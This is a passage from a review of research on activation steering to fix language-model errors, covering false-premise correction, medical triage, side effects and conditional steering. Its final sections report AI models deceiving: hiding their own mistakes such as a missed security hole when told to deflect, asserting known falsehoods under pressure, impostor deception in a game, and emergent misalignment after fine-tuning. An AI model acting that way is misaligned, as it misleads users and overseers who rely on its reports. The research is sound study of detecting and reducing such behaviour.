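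Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error whether the false claim stands alone or appears in a work request. Their measurements don't fully support this, because they made none on true claims, and a surprising truth might look the same. Better evidence is that the model corrects the claim when it stands alone. The framing did change the model's attention. In the early layers, the last token of a work request attended to the false claim only about 0.6 times as much as when the claim stood alone. In the late layers it attended to the claim more than twice as much, but by then the model's state had already moved toward going along with the request.

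The researchers took 30 other premises and computed the model's average state just before the reply when the premise stood alone, minus the average when it sat in a work request. They added the resulting direction at layer 11, about a third of the way through the network, at every step of the reply. With this steering, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 78 of the 134 premises (58.2%), compared with 20.5% when instructed to check the user's facts and 12.7% with ITI. In a trial on 20 premises, the model corrected half with this direction and a tenth with a random one, so most of the effect was specific to the direction.

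In one success, a user asked for the plot of *The Silmarillion*, mistakenly saying that Tolkien had finished and published it in 1968. The steered model replied that Tolkien died in 1973 and that his son edited the book for publication in 1977. The steered model still accepted that the Model S launched in 2008. A second method from the same paper, which amplifies the model's representation of the suspicious words, caught the wrong date, but its reply also said that Tesla first unveiled the car in 2012, when the prototype had appeared in 2009. This second method corrected 32.8% of the premises overall.

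The 58.2% for Qwen includes replies that expressed doubt but still went along with the premise. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers counted only full corrections, and the rate rose from 39.6% to 53.7%. It started above zero because they had chosen the premises from Qwen's failures. ITI lowered Llama's rate from 39.6% to 20.1%.

Steering also lowered Qwen's accuracy on 233 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 77.6% to 61.0%. Llama's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. The scoring may explain some of both changes, since the researchers left out replies that ran over the length limit and assigned a random letter when they couldn't find an answer in a reply.

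The experiment did not test the steered model on requests with true premises, so we can't tell whether steering made it better at spotting errors or just more likely to contradict the user. A model that answered every request with "the premise of your request contains significant factual errors" would have scored well on these 134 requests.

### Emergencies the model missed

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical triage, counted the right answers that steering made wrong. It used 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians judged 144 of them hazardous, for instance because of an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs, and 256 benign. Qwen2.5-7B recommended urgent action for only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), while a probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

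The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but an AUROC and a detection rate are different quantities, so subtracting one from the other means little. The detection rate was also underestimated, because the researchers searched the replies for set phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed wordings such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, the detection rate was 73%.

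Much of the probe's success may come from differences in vocabulary and style between the hazardous and benign cases, which mostly came from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only a case's source would have an AUROC of 0.83. The real probe did much better, but it already reached 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing.

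The researchers tried four ways to make a model act on the signal. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a developer can turn up or down. Another split Qwen's activations into thousands of features, found 3,695 that were associated with hazards, and fixed the top 20 at the values they had when the model caught a hazard. The other two subtracted the model's average state for hazards it had missed from its average state for those it had caught, then added the resulting direction at layer 22 or 23. The table shows the best setting for each, along with the control that changed random concepts.

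| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| 20 random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| 20 hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Direction added at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Direction added at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

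The concept method had no effect beyond what random interference could produce. Its best setting switched the hazard concepts off, which should have made the model less alert to danger. Fixing the features changed no outcomes. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but the result would be the same if the edit had never taken effect.

Adding the correctness direction helped when the push was strong. With a strength of α = 1 at layer 23, it corrected five hazards and lost five, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. At α = 5, it corrected ten more hazards than it lost, while the random direction lost six more than it corrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at α = 10. They also computed the direction from the same hazards they steered, which may make the result look better than it would on new patients.

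### When steering does more good than harm

Whether the corrections outweigh the losses depends on the model's accuracy, and a simple rule gives the dividing line. Let *p* be the share of answers the model gets right without steering, *c* the correction rate and *d* the disruption rate. Steering corrects a share *c*(1 − *p*) of all answers and breaks a share *dp*. It raises accuracy only if

c(1 − p) > dp

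which rearranges to

p < c / (c + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, and a model already above it will get worse. The intervention imagined earlier, with rates of 30% and 10%, breaks even at 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

For the best triage method, *c* is 19/79, or 0.241, and *d* is 4/65, or 0.062, so the break-even detection rate is about 80%. Qwen's detection rate was well below that, at 45%, so steering helped, with a net gain of 15 hazards out of 144. For switching off hazard concepts in Steerling-8B, the break-even rate is 27%. That model had caught 36% of the hazards in this test, so steering made its results worse.

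The figure of 0.80 is uncertain because it rests on only four broken answers. If the true correction rate were at the bottom of its 95% confidence interval and the true disruption rate at the top, the break-even point would be 0.52. With both at the favourable ends, it would be 0.93. The better search of the replies also puts Qwen's detection rate at 73%, much closer to the break-even point. At the same correction and disruption rates, steering would then catch a net of only about two more hazards per 100, instead of ten. Even that gain may be an overestimate, since some of the 19 "corrected" replies may already have recommended action in words that the first search missed.

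This count covers only hazards, but steering toward "urgent" can also add false alarms. Qwen raised 40 false alarms on the 256 benign cases before steering, and Basu and colleagues don't report how many it raised afterwards. If steering added 15, the total number of right answers would not change. A hospital would be unlikely to weigh the two kinds of error equally, though. If it considered one missed emergency as bad as ten false alarms, steering would still be worthwhile as long as it added fewer than 150 false alarms.

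False alarms matter more when hazards are rare, and only 6% of the real patient messages were hazardous. In 1,000 such messages, raising the detection rate by ten percentage points would catch about six more hazards, while raising the false-alarm rate by just one point would add about nine false alarms.

Chen and colleagues' 134 test cases were all failures, so their result doesn't measure how often steering spoils a good reply. With *p* at zero, the same arithmetic gives a net gain for any intervention that corrects anything. Suppose instead that a developer steers the model on 1,000 work requests, 50 with a false premise that the model would fail to challenge and 950 that are sound. A correction rate of 58.2% would repair 29 replies. If the steered model wrongly objected to just over 3% of the sound requests, it would spoil as many replies as it repaired.

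### Twenty-nine settings without a gain

Medical exam questions give a cleaner test because each has one right option, so an experiment can count every answer that steering changes. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer about 10,000 questions ten times each, reasoning step by step. He focused on questions the model got right in at least six attempts but wrong in others. He calls the errors on these questions overthinking if the reasoning ran to more than 200 tokens, but nearly all wrong attempts did, so the term mostly means an error on a question the model usually gets right. These errors made up 31% of the wrong attempts, and steering should reduce them if it can help a model say what it knows.

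The signal was real but not strong. Probes could tell overthinking errors from other errors 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other", and from correct answers 81.5% of the time. Before the model began its answer, a probe could hardly detect overthinking, with a balanced accuracy of 54.4% where chance is 50%. Most of the signal appeared during the reasoning, when some of the damage may already have happened.

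Liu tried 29 ways of steering Llama on 1,273 new questions, varying the strength, the layer, the number of layers and the source of the direction (averages, probes or combinations of both). No setting reliably raised accuracy. The largest gain was 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and several settings did clear harm. Nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 points.

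Steering had a substantial effect, changing between 38% and 56% of the answers Liu examined in detail. In one typical setting, it corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and made 17.4% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, steering breaks even if the model's accuracy without it is 64.8%. The actual figure was 65.1%, so accuracy fell by 0.2 points. An intervention that merely reshuffles answers can also produce a 32% correction rate, which would look impressive in a study that tested only failures. If a model that is right 65% of the time answered every question afresh, it would correct about 65% of its errors, replace about 35% of its right answers with wrong ones, and be no more accurate than before.

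Liu tested steering only when a probe predicted a wrong answer, which should in principle protect the right ones. On 300 questions, the versions that switched on and off this way ranged from a loss of 3 points in accuracy to a gain of 2.7, and none of these changes was distinguishable from chance. Constant steering lowered accuracy by 8 points. The probe was trained on finished answers, and when Liu applied it in the middle of the reasoning, it rated more than 93% of tokens as probably leading to a wrong answer. The probe's confidence on a question also didn't predict whether steering would help.

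Liu's explanation is that the direction for overthinking errors overlaps with the average direction separating right answers from all kinds of errors. This shared direction accounted for 88% of the overthinking direction's squared length in Llama and 85% in Qwen. Some overlap is inevitable, since overthinking errors are themselves errors. When Liu shuffled the labels among the different kinds of error, the overlap still averaged 63%.

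Liu's experiments suggest that the shared overthinking direction matters to the task. Pushing activations along it lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made no difference on average. The numbers that mark an error therefore seem to be partly the same numbers the model needs to work out the answer, as in the two-number model, where one number affected two decisions. Correct reasoning may also depend on the overthinking direction itself. Either way, a developer can't shift it without disturbing the reasoning.

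To check his code, Liu used it to make the model refuse more borderline requests, and refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50. The refusal direction had almost no overlap with the shared error direction. He suggests that low overlap may predict whether steering will work, though he has only these two cases to compare.

Liu partly overcame this obstacle by training a small network that computes a different change for each state instead of always adding the same one. This raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct answers wrong.

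### Changing a habit or changing an answer

The failures share a problem that overlap alone doesn't explain, which is that steering uses the same direction for every question even though the right answer changes. Apart from a rescaling step, adding a vector to the model's final state raises the logit for "Honolulu" by the same amount whether the question is about Barack Obama or Abraham Lincoln. If the vector is added earlier in the network, later layers can turn it into different words for different questions, but the vector itself still contains no information about which city is right. On Liu's exam questions, steering often made the model favour one option letter, choosing it for 33% to 52% of all questions.

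Rana's moves, by contrast, usually produced the right answer, but he used a different direction for each pair of answers and took the target from the answer key. *Hidden Commitment* describes a similar limit. Its method could steer a small Qwen model toward relying on either of two contradictory documents, but someone still has to know which document is right.

A fixed direction is better suited to changing a habit that should hold across many questions, such as whether to challenge a premise, refuse a request or admit ignorance. Chen and colleagues' direction made the model more inclined to object but contained nothing about Tolkien, so the model supplied the dates itself. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut the share of questions it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. Changing a habit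 can also improve answers indirectly. *ChainSearch* (2026) cites work in which steering a model to reflect more raised its accuracy, although the direction encoded reflection, not correctness.

Sadeghi and Becker found that steering could make an unsure model more cautious, but it had little effect on confident mistakes and seldom corrected an error. They asked three models questions about fairly obscure facts, sampled five extra answers to each, and steered the models toward "unknown". The models said they didn't know 18 to 44 percentage points more often where they had seldom repeated their wrong answer, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept repeating it. Even where one of the extra answers had been right, steering rarely led the model to give that answer.

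Triage fits this pattern less well. Raising an alarm is a habit much like challenging a premise, yet the best method still missed 60 of the 79 hazards it was supposed to recover. The steering may have been too weak, since corrections rose from 5 to 19 between α = 1 and α = 10, the highest strength that Basu and colleagues tried at that layer. Or "hazard" may cover too many different situations, from a drug interaction to a privacy complaint, for one direction to work for all of them. Testing stronger steering might show which explanation is right, but only if the researchers also counted false alarms.

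## What else changes when a model is steered?

Shifting a model's state toward one answer or habit usually changes other things too. ITI made LLaMA-7B reply "I have no comment" more often, and the direction that led Qwen3.5-9B to challenge false premises came with a drop of almost 17 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. We should expect such side effects because of how models store information.

### Why one change brings others

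A model has to represent topics, tones, facts and other features, and there are far more of these than there are numbers in its state. The directions for these features therefore can't all be at right angles, so pushing the state along one direction also moves it along any others that overlap with that direction. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a push of length 10 along one moves the state by 2 along the other.

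Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure the unwanted part of a shift as

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where h is the state before steering, x is the state after it, and Σ records how the directions of other features are spread out. Because features tend to cluster, two pushes of the same length can do very different amounts of damage. A push toward a crowded region disturbs many features at once.

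A fixed vector also acts when there is nothing to correct. Developers usually add it at every token. If a 300-token reply contains one wrong date, they add the vector about 300 times, even though nearly all of those tokens were fine without it. Later tokens draw on the shifted states of earlier ones, so the changes can build up.

### Sixty-seven behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering toward one behaviour affects others. They listed 67 behaviours, such as being concise or disclosing uncertainty, and tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a direction for each behaviour and kept it only if steering along it reliably changed that behaviour, which left 47 to 52 directions per model. They then steered along each direction on 96 prompts at five strengths, avoiding strengths that broke the text.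 Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a reliable effect, so steering toward one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. Most of the effects were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. The number of side effects also varied a lot. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed 9.

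Many of these effects are versions of a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. This pattern explained about 64% of the variation, but about half of the reliable effects stayed largely the same after the researchers removed it.

The effects often differed depending on which behaviour the researchers steered. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A developer who steers a model to admit its doubts could therefore make its answers worse in another way.

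Steering toward one behaviour can change another even when the two steering directions are at right angles, because the direction added to produce a behaviour may differ from the direction the behaviour depends on. Suppose steering toward thoroughness adds 1 to an activation h₁, and steering toward uncertainty adds 1 to another activation, h₂. If the reply's thoroughness depends on h₁ − h₂ and its expressed uncertainty on 0.5·h₁ + h₂, then steering toward thoroughness also raises uncertainty by 0.5, and steering toward uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 1. The cosine similarity between the two steering directions is zero, so a developer relying on it would wrongly expect neither to affect the other behaviour.

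Developers often use such similarities to guess at side effects. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict when steering two behaviours affects each other with opposite signs. In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant they tried explained 23%. A low similarity to a direction associated with safety was no evidence that steering was safe. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) also found only a weak correlation (0.29) between the similarity of two directions and the effect of one behaviour on the other.

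### Truthfulness and other safety behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and measured the results on 17 datasets, focusing on behaviours that matter for safety. To summarise the side effects, they squared the change on each dataset outside the target area, averaged the squares and took the square root. Changes of +6, −8 and 0 points give about 5.8, whereas a plain average would give −0.7 because the gains and losses nearly cancel. The measure includes improvements as well as losses because the developer intended neither.

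Steering against hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements, moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Two methods made Llama invent fewer facts, but one made it contradict a document in the prompt more often and the other less often. Steering against bias changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen. Sycophancy and other social behaviours, such as needlessly prolonging a conversation, were among those that changed most, whichever behaviour was targeted. But one method reduced Llama's hallucinations and also improved some of its social behaviours.

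Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when standard checks find no problem, as Goyal and Daumé found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026).

### Losses outside the protected tests

A developer could try to limit the damage by setting a maximum acceptable loss. Raj did this for four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, steering each one toward and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, he looked for the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three protected benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then tested that strength on new questions.

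| Loss allowed | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

With a budget of 1 point, steering still changed the behaviour in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the capability tests. Some of these failures may be false alarms. Raj required the bottom of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the budget, and with about 1,500 questions per benchmark, a harmless intervention could fail that test by chance.

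The budget covered only the three benchmarks. At the steering strengths chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. This figure is rough because Raj used only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, also rose by 6.63%.

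Siu and colleagues found reasoning to be one of the most stable areas, but they tested it with multiple-choice questions. A GSM8K solution has many steps, so steering has more chances to cause a mistake. This may explain why the two studies' results differ, although they also chose their steering strengths differently.

Raj chose the steering strengths using two-choice questions, and the effects didn't always carry over to free writing. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering toward it. Steering against hallucination reduced it on the two-choice questions but not in free writing, where it averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. In 12 of 288 sets of replies, all from Llama 3.1, at least one reply was unfinished at the 4,096-token limit.

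### The steering window

The steering window is the range of strengths high enough to change a model's answer but low enough not to ruin its text. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that stronger steering increases the target behaviour, but beyond a certain range the model follows instructions less well and writes less fluently. Developers still find the right strength largely by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026).

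The range of steering strengths that change a model's answer without damaging its other abilities may narrow as models grow. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes a small test on Google's Gemma 3 models. While steered toward "owl", the models had to say what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) and solve five simple coding problems. Smaller models called the bird an owl while they could still write code, but the largest became incoherent first. Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

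This evidence is thin because the test used a handful of questions and a very simple steering method, and pushing a model away from a fact it knows well may be harder than pushing it toward one. A reader who commented on the post found no clear decline with size using a different method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion weights. In the older Pythia family, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts 5 of 23 concepts as steerable at 160 million weights and 9 at 6.9 billion, with little gain after 2.8 billion. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models are not necessarily easier to steer. Together, these results don't show a steady trend in either direction.

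Most of the evidence on side effects comes from small models. The studies by Ong, Siu, Raj and Nguyen and their colleagues cover models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. There are only scattered results for larger models. For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B lost coherence under strong steering. None of these studies measured side effects in a leading commercial model.

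### When a model recovers

The largest open model in these studies sometimes returned to the original question while the steering was still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday tasks while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it toward body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its second attempt was mostly about probability but also mentioned a law of optics.

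Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered replies. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, did so in fewer than 1%. None of the models restarted without steering. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that recovered without one. They also can't tell whether size, design or training explains the difference between Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller models.

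Much of the effect seems to come from the model reading its own text. When the researchers gave the unsteered 70B model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. Steering toward a right answer may therefore trigger fewer restarts, because the text would not look out of place. But if the model returns to its original answer, it undoes the developer's correction. Adding an instruction to get back on track when off-topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%, so a prompt written for another purpose could also interfere with steering.

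### From chat to agents

Developers usually set the steering strength in chat, where the model answers a single message. But they increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task in steps, call tools and read the results. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested whether the same strength works in both settings, using six models with 3 to 12 billion weights. The table shows the strength at which steering reached half its full effect. The units differ between models, so strengths can be compared only within a row.

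| Model | In chat | As an agent | Agent strength as a share of chat strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

A developer who kept the chat setting for Gemma would steer the agent about 1.6 times as hard as necessary. That could take the agent outside the range of strengths where steering works. In one of Pinto's tests, steering OLMo-2-7B as an agent had almost its full effect at strength 30 but none at 43, where the text had collapsed. Llama needed stronger steering as an agent than in chat, although a stricter analysis left this uncertain.

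In Pinto's experiments, steering had between 7% and 111% of its chat effect when Llama worked as an agent, depending on the strength. Testing a single strength in each setting could therefore suggest that steering barely transfers or that it works slightly better than in chat. The experiments concerned refusals, so the exact figures may not apply to steering for correctness, but a developer would have to measure the whole range of strengths in either case.

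### States that no prompt can produce

Developers normally test a model by giving it prompts. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt puts the unsteered model in exactly the state that steering produces.

Adding a vector to a model's state will almost certainly produce a state that no prompt could produce. A model with a vocabulary of three tokens that accepts prompts of one or two tokens has 3 + 9 = 12 possible prompts, so without steering, its state at the end of a prompt can take at most 12 values. Real models accept vastly more prompts, but still a finite number, whereas the possible states form a continuum.

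Developers compute the steering vector from the model's own activations, so it isn't random, and the proof has to account for that. Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered state and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They show it isn't zero everywhere. Even if someone chooses a vector that makes one steered state match a natural one, the states at the next token almost certainly differ.

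The theorem covers only exact matches. Even a vector too small to change a single word would create a state that no prompt can reach, so being unreachable doesn't make a state dangerous. In experiments on three models, the researchers found no prompts that even came close to the steered states, but they could try only a tiny fraction of all prompts.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that an attack that works through steering may not work through a prompt. Conversely, safety tests on the ordinary model never reach the states that steering creates, so good results don't carry over to the steered model. A developer who steers a model to correct its answers would need to repeat the tests with steering switched on, at the strength and in the setting planned for use.

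### Steering only when a detector fires

The most direct way to reduce side effects is to leave the model alone unless a probe detects a likely error. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), which studies correction by regenerating answers, gives a formula that applies to steering too. If e₀ is the share of wrong answers before correction, the share afterwards is

e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d·r_p) + (1 − e₀)·φ·ρ

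Here r_d is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and r_p is the share of those flagged answers that the correction fixes. Likewise, φ is the share of right answers that the detector flags, and ρ is the share of those flagged answers that the correction makes wrong. The correction rate defined earlier is then r_d·r_p, and the disruption rate is φ·ρ.

In the earlier example of a model that is wrong a tenth of the time, the intervention corrected 3 answers in 100 and broke 9. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and steering is applied only to flagged answers, which it corrects and breaks at the same rates as before. The intervention then corrects 2.4 answers in 100 and breaks 0.9, so a net loss of 6 correct answers becomes a net gain of 1.5.

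A weaker detector would not be enough. The best probe for Llama's errors on well-known associations, such as Obama and Chicago, had an AUROC of 0.69. If its scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of right answers would flag only about 28% of the errors. Steering would then correct about 0.8 of every 100 answers and turn 0.9 from right to wrong. Liu also tried using a probe to switch steering on and off, with no clear gain on medical questions.

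Using a detector to decide when to steer has worked better for habits, such as making unnecessary tool calls. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that steering constantly against these calls also suppressed legitimate ones. Steering only when a probe predicted a mistake cut the main error measure by 80% across six models, from 0.131 to 0.026, and raised a measure of success from 0.689 to 0.831.

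*GAPS* (2026) also chooses which numbers in the state to change at each step. It changes a number only if its current value fits the unwanted behaviour better than the wanted one. This cut Gemma-3's toxic output from 6.52% to 0.48% with the same loss of capability, no extra training and almost no delay. By default, the method treats unwanted and wanted behaviour as equally likely, so a developer who expects few errors would need to make it intervene less readily.

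Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering usually gave a better balance between the intended change and the side effects, but didn't remove the side effects. When they used it against hallucination in Llama, the model became more biased and did worse on moral questions. Conditional steering also worked poorly against bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts they had used to set the threshold, so steering came on too often.

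### Choosing a less harmful shift

Nguyen and colleagues' method, COAST, keeps steering on but chooses the shift more carefully. The developer decides how closely the new state should align with the target direction, and COAST keeps the state's length fixed. Many states meet both conditions, like the points along one latitude of a globe. COAST picks the one with the least expected collateral damage, using ordinary text to estimate which directions are harmful to disturb.

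In tests of one safety behaviour on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights, COAST preserved up to 20% more accuracy on unrelated tasks than adding a vector did, for the same steering success. It slowed the models by 0.9% to 4%. However, a simpler method that rotates the state toward the target without changing its length did almost as well, with average accuracy differing by no more than about a third of a percentage point in any model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the state's length fixed, and little from the search for the best point.

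Geometry also can't separate two decisions that depend on the same numbers, which may be why Liu's steering failed.

### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues tried to predict side effects before steering at all. They trained a probe for each behaviour, then fitted a linear map W that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later. If v is the steering direction and r is the probe for another behaviour, the forecast is the dot product

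(Wv)·r

Steering should increase the behaviour if the number is positive and decrease it if the number is negative. The thoroughness example used the same calculation but left out the layers in between.

Fitting the probes and the map took between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies per model, compared with about 128,000 steered replies for the full measurements. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

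The forecasts don't give the size of an effect. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change under steering identified the largest effects better than the method did. A developer could use that ranking to decide which behaviours to test first, and use the forecasts to guess whether each will increase or decrease. About a quarter of even the strongest forecasts had the wrong sign, so the developer would still have to run the tests.

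## Does an internal correction remove the fault or cover it?

Even if a steering vector corrects more answers than it breaks and does well in tests for side effects, one can still object that it hides the fault from users without removing it from the weights. Developers are then under less pressure to find the cause. The false answers return wherever the vector isn't applied, for instance when a customer runs the same weights on other software, and by then people trust the model more than they should.

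Most of this can be checked against experiments, though the claim about pressure is harder to test because it concerns how organisations behave.

### Steering a model toward honesty

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster and colleagues steered two fairly large open models in situations that pushed them to mislead. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a role and told it about a mistake it had made, such as missing a security hole in a code review. A user then asked about the work. Each of the 50 training scenarios had two versions that differed only in the closing instruction, which told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect.

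The researchers averaged the model's activations over each answer and fitted a probe to separate honest answers from dishonest ones. They used the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, as the steering direction v. Probe weights often make a poor steering direction, but in Llama they nearly matched the difference between the average honest and dishonest activations, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.94.

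They then compared three ways of using the direction. The fixed method adds the same vector to every token. The target and mirror methods first compute h·v, which measures how far the state h lies along the honesty direction, and leave the token alone if the result is above the probe's boundary m. Below the boundary, the target method moves the state to a set point on the honest side, while the mirror method reflects it across the boundary:

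h′ = h + 2α(m − h·v)·v

A token near the boundary hardly changes. With m = 2 and α = 1, a token at 1.9 moves only to 2.1, while a token at −1 moves to 5.

Another language model scored the honesty of the answers to 112 new scenarios from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be truthful, no steering | 93 | 94 |
| Told to deflect, no steering | 24 | 31 |
| Told to deflect, fixed method | 75 | 80 |
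| Told to deflect, target method | 77 | 66 |
| Told to deflect, mirror method | 62 | 54 |

In Llama, steering closed between 55% and 77% of the gap the instruction had created, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points with the fixed method and 16 with the target method, but only 3 with the mirror method. Many tokens from ordinary exam questions lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method moved them a long way unnecessarily.

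These scores come from steering both the prompt and the reply. When the researchers steered only the reply's tokens, Llama's honesty reached just 38 to 42. Most of the effect therefore depended on changing how the model processed its prompt, which contained the instruction to deflect. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering weakens the instruction's influence before the model starts to write. If so, the vector acts on the cause of the falsehood within a single conversation rather than only hiding a false answer, although the model would still follow the same instruction the next time.

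### How far the same vector reaches

The researchers next applied this honesty direction in settings not used to compute it, including MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to. Steering raised Llama's share of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with the fixed method and 75.5% with the mirror method. The gains were largest on known facts and smaller on questions about statistics.

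This kind of dishonesty also occurs in leading commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

In another test, copies of Llama played *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors have to deceive the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty alone because, they say, neither method measurably harmed the model's abilities. But the target method had lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, so its impostors may have played worse for that reason, which makes the mirror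 result safer evidence.

The most revealing test used a model with a fault in its weights. Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it misbehave in unrelated areas too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team produced this effect in Llama by training it on risky financial material, then steered it with the direction they had computed before that training.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honest answers on MASK | Misaligned answers to other questions | Mean alignment score (higher is better) |
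|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful training | 56.3% | 0% | 98.7 |
| After it, no steering | 46.2% | 40.7% | 45.2 |
| After it, target method | 79.4% | 24.2% | 60.9 |
| After it, mirror method | 74.6% | 20.8% | 60.6 |

After steering, the model had a better honesty score on MASK than it did before it was damaged. But it still gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the other questions, though it had originally given none. A developer who tracked only the honesty score would have concluded that the problem was solved when about half of it remained. This supports the worry about false reassurance, but it also shows that the symptoms don't always vanish, since they were still visible on a second measure.

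Steering changed no weights, so switching the vector off restores the unsteered results in both tables. Llama again scores 24 for honesty when told to deflect, and 40.7% of the damaged model's answers are again misaligned.

The vector was effective in more situations than the objection implies. It worked whether the fault came from pressure in a prompt, the incentives of a game or a brief fine-tuning run, and it kept working through five rounds of questioning in conversations where the model had several failures to disclose. But brief fine-tuning changes a model much less than developing a new version does, and the settings don't carry over between model families. The best layer was 26 out of 80 in Llama and 32 out of 64 in Qwen. A developer who replaced the model and kept the old settings could lose the correction without noticing.

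### Folding a vector into the weights

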